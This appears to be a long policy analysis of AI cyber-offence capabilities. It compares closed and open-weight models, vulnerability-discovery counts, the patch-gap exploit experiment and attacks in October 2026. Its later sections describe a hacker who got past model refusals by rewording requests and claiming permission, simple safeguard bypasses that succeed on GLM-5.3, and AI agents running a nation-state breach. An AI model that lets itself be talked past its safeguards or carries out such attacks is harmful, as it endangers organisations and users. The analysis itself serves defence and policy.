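GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol looks much smaller on short tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all of the network attack challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on 94%. In vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack, which would explain part of why the gap is wider on long tasks. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

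Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run company network. Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that nobody was watching for intruders and that a set-up error gave the model an early advantage. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of defenders matters. On evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

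AISI has so far reported results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, it is unknown whether OpenAI leads its rivals on this range, or by how much.

### Why a closed rival is not the same as a download

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so a public subscriber to GPT-6.2 Astra can't expect the same results. A rival's general release only partly ends a developer's exclusivity, because most users get a model that refuses some of the work and runs on servers where the company can monitor them and cut off their access.

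OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to talk its models into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once against GPT-6 Astra and an over 99% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, so refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. But failed attempts on OpenAI's service can also alert the company. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, and it monitors those users across a longer stretch of their conversations. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can make thousands of attempts without anyone noticing.

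Companies can also give people they trust earlier access or looser limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic does in its three-tier programme. An attacker's access then depends on the loosest tier they can get into. Account checks are not very reliable. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts were behind the distillation campaigns.

Still, a company can limit how long an attacker uses its model by closing the account or withdrawing the model. The first broadly available rival to Mythos Preview came sixteen days after it, and the first downloadable rival that could build complete exploits came about 4.7 months after it. An attacker who could get around OpenAI's safeguards therefore had some of the ability after sixteen days, while one who needed to avoid monitoring had to wait for the downloadable model.

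### The pressure to release and the case for coordination

The minimum rule gives each developer a reason not to hold back. A company that withholds a model loses sales for as long as it does so, but it keeps the ability scarce only until the fastest rival releases its own. Withholding also has drawbacks for security, because defenders outside the chosen group go without the model and the company learns less about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

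The same rule makes an agreement between developers valuable, because the signatories' release dates no longer count. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in April to give models of this strength only to vetted users, the next known match for Mythos Preview would have been GLM-5.3, and exclusivity could have lasted about 4.7 months instead of sixteen days. That is an upper limit, because another closed developer might have released something similar first.

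The companies' recent proposals mostly concern how fast they train models rather than who may use the finished ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

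On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. If its closest rival were sixteen days behind and did not slow down, the delay would hold back the frontier by only sixteen days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei therefore also calls for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and limits on AI systems improving themselves, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps.

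OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the essay *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. They propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also defend competition, which they say drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had hurt the company competitively.

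An agreement needs a measure that every company can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Companies would not pass a first perplexity limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

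Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said on 4 December that the companies' figures can't be compared because each company tests on its own private code. He also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but GPT-4o scores 127 points and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index.

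The objection is especially strong for hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so a limit based on pretraining would treat them as identical despite the large difference in their exploit scores.

The companies would also have to trust one another. Kaplan's post includes a role for embedded evaluators, but the Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in OpenAI's essays. Without one, a company that kept to the agreement couldn't tell whether its rivals were doing the same, and would have the same reason to release as before.

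Even a well-enforced American agreement would leave out the developers most likely to publish weights. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. Giving defenders time to repair software is a more modest aim, and a few extra months could help. But if American companies delay their models while Chinese developers continue at the same pace, the American and Chinese release dates move closer together and defenders gain no extra time between them.

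## Vulnerabilities found in real software by closed and open-weight systems

Most benchmarks use known flaws, so they can't measure how well a model finds new ones. Flaws found in real products leave little doubt that both closed and open-weight models can find real vulnerabilities, but they are a poor measure of the lag. Open-weight models appear to be anywhere from four months to a year and a half behind, depending on which finds one compares.

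### Early finds in 2024 and 2025

In autumn 2024 Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on a closed model, found a previously unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers confirmed the flaw and fixed it before it reached an official release. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) also mentions flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL that AI-written test programs exposed in 2024.

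DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The competing systems had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help. They found 18 real flaws, as well as many that the organisers had planted, and wrote patches for 11 real flaws. The systems combined language models with older testing tools, so the result can't be credited to any one model.

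### Project Glasswing's counts

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic reported that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity with Claude Mythos Preview. The partners counted these themselves, and Anthropic gave no total for how many outsiders had confirmed or how many the partners had fixed. Among the partners, Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

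Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were also serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious, assuming the checkers didn't start with the most convincing reports.

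By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had sent them from 281 projects, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said that the usual 90 days for preparing a fix had not passed and that it might have missed some patches. But it also said that some maintainers were overloaded and had asked it to send reports more slowly.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months into the project. The total had grown to 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 2,736. Of those, maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger.

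Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of the findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawals than fixes. This isn't strong evidence against the claim, since rejecting a bad report usually takes less time than repairing a real flaw. Withdrawals make up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if Anthropic is right. However, another 2,096 reports had no confirmed fix yet, and some of those may also be wrong.

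Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Counts of serious flaws based on Claude's ratings are therefore probably much too high.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Rated high or critical | Confirmed | Fixed | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
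| Glasswing partners | 22 May | No total given | Over 10,000 | No total given | No total given | The partners |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May | 23,019 | 6,202, by the model | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 97 | Anthropic, with outside firms checking |
| The same scan | About five months after launch | 26,153 | No total given | No total given | 202 or 421 | Anthropic; Garrity compared its records |
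| Z.ai's ledger | 18 August | 2,436 | 1,097 | No total given | No total given | Z.ai |

### A study of Glasswing's effect on disclosures

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used public records instead of company announcements. A disclosed flaw usually gets a standard identifier, called a CVE, with a publication date and a list of affected products. Mosk collected 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws listed only in China's national database.

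The study compares 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms. The 13 are the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models, so none of the Chinese firms could use Mythos Preview. For each firm in each month from October 2025 to September 2026, Mosk fitted:

ln(1 + N) = a + m + β × G + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities published. Each firm has its own constant, a, because Microsoft always discloses more than a small router maker. Each month has its own constant, m, to account for anything that affects all firms at once. G is 1 if the firm has access to Mythos Preview that month and 0 otherwise, so β measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did.

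The estimate of β was 0.784, which means the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms' (e^0.784 ≈ 2.2), or about 36 more flaws per Glasswing firm per month. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few Glasswing firms, and its 95% range is roughly 40% to 240%. The effect disappeared when Mosk repeated the calculation with a false launch date a year earlier.

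The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, so the extra flaws weren't mostly trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing access checks, rose about as much as flaws that a crash or a crafted input can reveal. The median time between a firm reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the extra flaws weren't old reports. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

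Mythos Preview's share of the increase is less certain. Chinese firms couldn't use Anthropic's other models either, including Opus 4.6, which went on sale in February. When Mosk added a separate term for the months from February onwards, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, and the February term accounted for an increase of 57%. Some partners already had Mythos Preview in March, so the February term probably includes part of its effect.

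Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China and found an increase of only about 40%. The figure is probably low mainly because this comparison stops in May. Against the Chinese firms, the increase was also fairly small in the first two months of access, at about 27% and 68%. Some of the 26 may also have had access, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations that it didn't name. Anthropic said in its May update that Oracle, one of the 26, was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

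After the launch, outside researchers, who often earn bounties for reporting flaws, changed where they looked. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Mosk warns that part of the decline may have started before the launch.

Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. Before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure. The share of flaws that attackers exploited fell because the total number disclosed grew. The numbers are too small to detect anything less than a doubling of attacks, and they are not evidence that finding flaws early prevented any attacks.

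Disclosures are also an incomplete record of discoveries. The estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, while Glasswing's partners reported over 10,000 serious flaws in about one month. Many of these flaws were probably still secret in September, and others may never get a CVE. JPMorganChase, one of the 13, made no disclosures during the period. Vendors fixed flaws reported through one bounty programme as quickly as before, but that doesn't show how fast they are fixing undisclosed ones.

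The Chinese firms aren't an ideal comparison group. Even the 27 best-known ones disclosed only about five flaws a month each before the launch, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm. Using only those 27 reduces the estimated increase to about 90%. VulDB, an independent organisation that assigns many of the identifiers for Chinese products, also assigned far fewer of them between May and July (18 in July, down from 172 in April), which would make Glasswing's effect look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules, but public data can't rule out that the authorities withheld some flaws.

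Mosk's method might eventually give an estimate of the lag. Chinese firms have been able to download GLM-5.3 since about 28 August. If it helps them as much as Mythos Preview helped the Glasswing firms, their disclosures should start to rise within a few months. The study's main comparison ends in September, too early to show whether they do.

### Z.ai's ledger

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it pointed to a public ledger of flaws in software including the Linux kernel, the database Redis, FreeBSD and WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. Four days later, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian company noze, the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. Only 53 were public, and outsiders couldn't check the other 2,383.

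The ledger provides little information about GLM-5.3 specifically. According to Axios, Z.ai credits the findings to its GLM models in general, so older models may have found many of them. The security company Clouditera submitted 56% of the findings, and another security company and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted a further 30%. These groups have skilled staff, and the totals don't show how much of the work the models did.

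People may have done much of the work if many of the vulnerabilities were found with GLM-5.2. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that outside tests supported only the narrow claim that the model can assist with security analysis, but did not show that it matched Anthropic's restricted models at finding zero-days on its own.

The evidence that GLM-5.3 can find a new flaw is clearer. In an Epoch AI experiment on building exploits from published fixes, it also found an unpublished flaw that let it escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla fixed the flaw on 27 October, according to a news item titled *GLM-5.3* on the Russian site Linux.org.ru.

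### Inferring a lag from first finds

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take one kind of discovery and count the time from the first by a closed model to the first by an open-weight model. The table gives this lag for three kinds of discovery.

| Kind of find | Closed system | Open-weight system | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown memory flaw in a widely used library | Big Sleep, autumn 2024 | GLM-5.1 in the IronCurtain harness, reported no earlier than mid-April 2026 | About 18 |
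| An unknown flaw in Firefox | Claude Opus 4.6, fixed in February 2026 | GLM-5.3, fixed on 27 October 2026 | About 8 |
| A public claim of over a thousand serious flaws | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Z.ai's GLM models, 14 August 2026 | 4.2 |

The date for GLM-5.1 is based on Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, because IronCurtain's developer, Provos, used that model to assess the flaw. An open-weight model may well have found a comparable flaw earlier without anyone publicising it. Google had a team working on Big Sleep, while few people had reason to search with open-weight models when better closed ones were on sale. The 18-month gap therefore probably reflects a difference in effort as much as in ability.

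The Firefox comparison is better because the target is the same, but it still has problems. About two of the eight months passed between the release of GLM-5.3's weights and Mozilla's fix. By the time GLM-5.3 was available, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws found by Claude models. Those models had missed the flaw GLM-5.3 found, unless it was in newer code, so it may have been harder to find than the ones Opus 4.6 found in February. An open-weight model could perhaps have found the easier flaws that Opus 4.6 found months earlier than GLM-5.3 found this one.

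The 4.2-month lag is consistent with the lags measured on benchmarks but doesn't independently confirm them. Anthropic and Z.ai each publicised its count when it announced a new model, so the figure is only the time between the two announcements.

### What distorts the comparison

Glasswing's partners had usage credits from Anthropic and staff who already knew the code. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But it noted that higher spending could explain much of the rise, since older models might have found many of the same flaws in an equally large search.

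The number of flaws found also depends on the software searched. Programs written in languages such as C tend to have more memory errors, which are the easiest flaws for a model to find and confirm. Mosk found that before the launch, memory errors made up 33% of the Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws, compared with about 16% at other firms outside China. A search of operating systems and browsers would therefore probably find more flaws than an equally good search of ordinary web applications.

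Publication dates are an unreliable guide to when a flaw was found, because finders usually wait 90 days before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. In June, VulnCheck reported that 168 of Anthropic's findings would reach the 90-day deadline within a month. China also forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix is available. A publication date can therefore be three months or more after the discovery, which is almost as long as the lag being measured.

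The first strong model to search a program leaves fewer flaws for the next one to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, all equally hard to find. One model finds 60, and the maintainers fix them. A second model that is just as good then finds 60% of the remaining 40, or 24. In practice, the first model finds the easy flaws, so the second would probably find even fewer.

Earlier searches may explain Mythos Preview's poor results on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Epoch AI, curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. Garrity counts one of those four as a real bug that wasn't a security problem. Because the earlier scanners had searched the code first, the result is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with them.

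Public records often don't show that a model was involved. Mosk identified the finders of 73% of the CVEs, and only 14 of those 41,299 finders are AI systems. If a credit names a researcher "using Claude", Mosk counts the researcher as the finder. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to mention it, so the records may omit more finds by open-weight models than by closed ones.

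### Rediscovery on the same code

A better statistic would be the rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws a model finds when it searches an old version of the code without hints. Testers would choose programs with confirmed flaws, restore the versions from before the fixes, and give every model the same budget. They would then look for the earliest closed model that found at least as large a share as the open-weight model. This would measure the lag in months without distortion from differences in target, spending and search order.

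Nobody seems to have published a complete test of this kind, though three studies come close. One of them, HoF-Bench, measured rediscovery and its cost, but the scanner was told where to look and no frontier model was included. Another, the study of Java programs, compared GLM-5 with closed models on the same flaws, but it measured exploitation rather than open-ended discovery, and the models' costs were very unequal.

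The Windows study by Kim and colleagues most closely resembles a real search, because every model examined the same components without hints. But the models had equal token limits rather than equal budgets, and Kim and colleagues didn't report results for a series of older closed models, so the gap can't be converted into months.

Anthropic and Z.ai could supply a good test set, since both have long lists of undisclosed flaws, which are unlikely to be in another developer's training data. AISI or CAISI could run dated closed models and new open-weight ones on the affected code, and count the time people spend rejecting false reports against each model's budget. The flaws would have to come from both companies' lists, because a set containing only flaws that Mythos Preview found would exclude any it missed.

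## How much capability attackers need

Attackers need only a model good enough for their target. Many organisations run software with known flaws that they haven't fixed, and closed models from late 2025 could exploit some of those flaws. An open-weight model as good as those closed models would be enough to exploit the same flaws, however far it trails the frontier.

### Thresholds for different targets

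A target's threshold is the lowest level of model ability at which attacking it becomes worthwhile. The capability lag affects the target's safety only while:

open-weight ability < threshold ≤ frontier ability

Keeping frontier models closed helps protect a target only if the capability needed to attack it lies between that of the best open-weight model and that of the best frontier model. If the attack requires less, anyone with a suitable downloaded model can carry it out, and if it requires more, no model is good enough yet.

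The capability attackers need depends partly on the cost of each attempt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from a simple economic model in which attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend. If a successful attack is worth V and each attempt costs c, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above c/V. Suppose a dental practice's records are worth $10,000 to an extortionist. If an attempt uses $500 of a skilled person's time, more than 5% of attempts have to succeed. If an AI model does the work for $20, the required success rate falls to 0.2%. A cheap model can therefore be worth using even if it nearly always fails, at least against a target that won't notice the failures.

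The table applies the idea to a model about six months behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 was such a model in October, when Barry estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by six to seven months.

| Target | What the attacker needs | Is a model six months behind enough? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small organisation with unpatched software | A working attack on a flaw that is already public | Probably | One unskilled attacker broke into at least 14 companies with closed models from late 2025 |
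| Small, weakly defended company network | Many successful steps after getting in | Sometimes | Kimi K3 completed one of ten simulated attacks |
| Current version of Firefox, during the patch gap | A complete exploit based on a published fix | Yes, in tests | GLM-5.3 succeeded against six versions |
| Current version of Chrome, during the patch gap | A complete exploit based on a published fix | Not so far | GLM-5.3 failed after about $100,000 of computing |
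| Hardened company network | A long attack on well-configured systems | Apparently not | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets even from GPT-6 Astra |

The capability an attacker needs changes over time. It rises when a flaw is fixed, because the attacker has to find another one, and falls when an exploit is published, because reusing an attack takes less skill than inventing one. Software that nobody maintains gets no fixes, so it can only get easier to attack. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that much old software, including the software in many internet-connected devices, has no security team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched at all.

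### Why many organisations stay exposed

Murphy and Stone call organisations "trailing-edge" when they rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates slowly. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Some firms without a written policy presumably still get automatic updates, so the 32% figure may overstate the problem.

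Large companies can be just as slow. On 6 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. The credit agency Equifax started patching at once but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier that it needed automatic patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company hadn't acted on the advice.

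Those attackers had 68 days between the announcement and the break-in, but they might need far less time now. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit for a critical flaw nine hours after its disclosure and then used it against government customers.

The WannaCry attack, also in 2017, shows how a published exploit reduces the capability attackers need. The attackers didn't have to discover the flaw, because they used a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and that outsiders later leaked. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but WannaCry still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The US government attributed it to North Korea.

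Murphy and Stone think most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. They expect AI to end this protection by doing more of the work, letting less skilled people attack, and removing some of the human traces that help investigators identify culprits. They also expect models to turn disclosed vulnerabilities into exploits faster, so even today's fastest patching will be too slow.

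Attacks may also be scarce because criminals hold back to avoid provoking governments. If so, making attacks cheaper would have less effect. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would last if there were many more attackers, because they would find it harder to coordinate. Attackers also can't reliably predict the damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, for example, said afterwards that it hadn't meant to cause fuel shortages.

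Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall is a different question. Murphy and Stone cite a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides favours attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high, because a defender who spends enough can find nearly all of a system's flaws. That result is encouraging for companies that spend heavily on security, such as Google, but not for those that spend very little.

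### Epoch AI's patch-gap study

Installing every update doesn't always protect software from an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them to users. The researchers tested whether the model could use those fixes to attack people who had installed every available update.

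Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. Mozilla describes its early fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security. The researchers first told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. It then chose the flaws and how to combine them without human help.

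The goal was a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. An attacker could use this to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people signed in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

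The six successes out of six are counted by Firefox version, not by attempt. The versions were 156.0, 157.0 and 158.0, plus a minor update to each, so the results are closer to three independent successes than to six. Three out of three is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. All the exploits for the most recent versions also relied on the unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October, because the published fixes alone were not enough. Ament and colleagues expect the 27 October fix to make similar attacks harder.

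The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the researchers spent. Their work on Firefox cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of six exploits, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker might need less preparation, particularly now that Epoch AI has shown the approach can work, and could spread the cost over many later versions. The researchers meant the experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person might struggle to set it up.

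The researchers also spent around $100,000 attempting a similar attack on Chrome with GLM-5.3, but it failed. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open-weight models, because the attack might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model. They also didn't test open-weight models on programs whose source code is secret.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had already built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built exploits that gained full control of Windows from 8 of 21 kernel patches, without access to the source code. Anthropic's public models built fewer exploits, even with their safeguards off.

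An attacker who can choose among patches has better odds than these rates suggest. If a release contained five patches like those in Anthropic's test, and the model's chances on each were independent, the model would have a 95% chance of exploiting at least one. GLM-5.3 could also choose among patches, which may partly explain how a model no better than Mythos Preview succeeded against every version.

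Ament and colleagues described the task as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked it. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple methods of getting around safeguards worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 but failed on Anthropic's safeguarded models.

A working exploit is only part of an attack, because the attacker must also get people to visit the page hosting it and then use what it steals. Firefox updates weekly and each exploit can take up to two days to build, so the attacker may have only a few days to do this.

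### Does restricting Mythos still matter?

If older models are enough for most attacks, withholding the newest one may do little good. The security researcher Joshua Saxe and the newsletter writer Tom Uren made similar arguments in June 2026, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe emphasised privacy more than ability. Attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, because the companies kept logs. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. Saxe considered it the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks, and thought training it to stop refusing would be trivial. It could run on eight data-centre processors "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expected criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

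Private models could help with scams against individuals, ransomware attacks on organisations and state espionage. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of this activity, so a model that is fairly good at many tasks could change it more than one that excels at finding zero-days. Most defenders couldn't use Mythos, even though Anthropic could have watched for misuse. Saxe wants defenders and security vendors to get the best models quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

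Saxe repeats reports that GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Tests by CAISI and AISI put it level with the older Opus 4.6. The lower result doesn't weaken Saxe's argument much, because Saxe's threshold is the ability to work through long tasks, which Saxe says models first reached with Opus 4.5.

The claim that logging had held attackers back is harder to establish. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS Research, which had a copy of the hacker's working files, found that the instructions were often vague and that Claude supplied much of the skill the hacker lacked. The hacker had also edited a CV on the server used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past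 every flag by rewording the request and claiming to have permission.

The risk of exposure clearly didn't deter that person, though it may have deterred more careful attackers, who would leave less evidence either way.

Uren concludes that ordinary hacking no longer needs frontier models. He thinks the same hacker could now get similar results from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that people can run on their own machines. This is a plausible judgement rather than a test result. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should concentrate on improving security.

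The word "moot" in Uren's title overstated the evidence at the time. Uren acknowledged that open-weight models couldn't run fully automated campaigns and were mainly speeding up the work of experts. In June, these models also couldn't build complete browser exploits under ExploitBench's usual conditions. Restricting Mythos Preview did little to protect companies like those in the OALABS case, but until GLM-5.3 came out in August, it may have protected people who kept their browsers up to date.

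On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. Lambert's main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and had been available for over a month without much visible harm.

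Lambert was responding to predictions that seemed exaggerated. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Lambert thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos was more reasonable.

GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's partners had spent more than four months looking for flaws, and Mozilla alone had fixed hundreds. Attackers in April would have faced software without those repairs. One would therefore also expect a quiet September if the restriction had worked. And one month is a short time for criminals to adopt a model, use it and get caught.

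On 30 October, after a wave of serious disclosures, Lambert still largely stood by the earlier argument but was "nervous about it". Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, and gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much disruption is tolerable, and more data on attacks won't settle that part.

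### Black October and known attacks

"Black October" became a name for a run of software flaws and security incidents in the second half of October 2026. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Details leaked before the fixes were ready, so the developers had to schedule emergency releases. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a flaw in GitLab, a tool software teams use to store and manage code, that could let attackers run programs on a server without logging in. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected twelve years of releases. Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight sets of problems from about a week, including one in which someone accidentally posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

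Most of these were discoveries of flaws, not attacks. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) links the name to both AI-assisted discovery and reported incidents, so the two are easy to confuse. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders with strong closed models are finding and fixing more flaws. Lambert partly shares this view and sees news of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system is working. But attackers also learn from each disclosure about a flaw that some organisations will be slow to fix.

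At least one attacker tried to use the GitLab flaw, against a server belonging to Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The maintainers had already upgraded GitLab, but *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the upgrade had left the flaw open in Ruby, the programming language GitLab relies on. They were still exposed after updating, much as Equifax was through its forgotten application, and they rebuilt the server.

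The clearest case since August of attackers using AI is the breach of ConnectWise, which makes software for IT service providers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the breach to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents carry out an attack with little human input.

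IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reports that the group took over the identities of several ConnectWise cloud applications, then reached more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. In several attacks, it gained privileged access in under three hours from choosing the organisation. The group had been using the ARTEX framework against hundreds of organisations since at least September, and investigators had earlier linked ARTEX to breaches at South Korean financial institutions.

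An ordinary script can make thousands of sign-in attempts a minute, so that rate is weak evidence of the model's ability. The three-hour break-ins are better evidence, because someone or something had to decide what to do at each step. Microsoft, quoted in Burke (2026), *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, stresses that agents can work at nights and weekends and try several routes at once. These advantages come more from plentiful labour than from exceptional skill, which supports the view that attackers often don't need frontier models.

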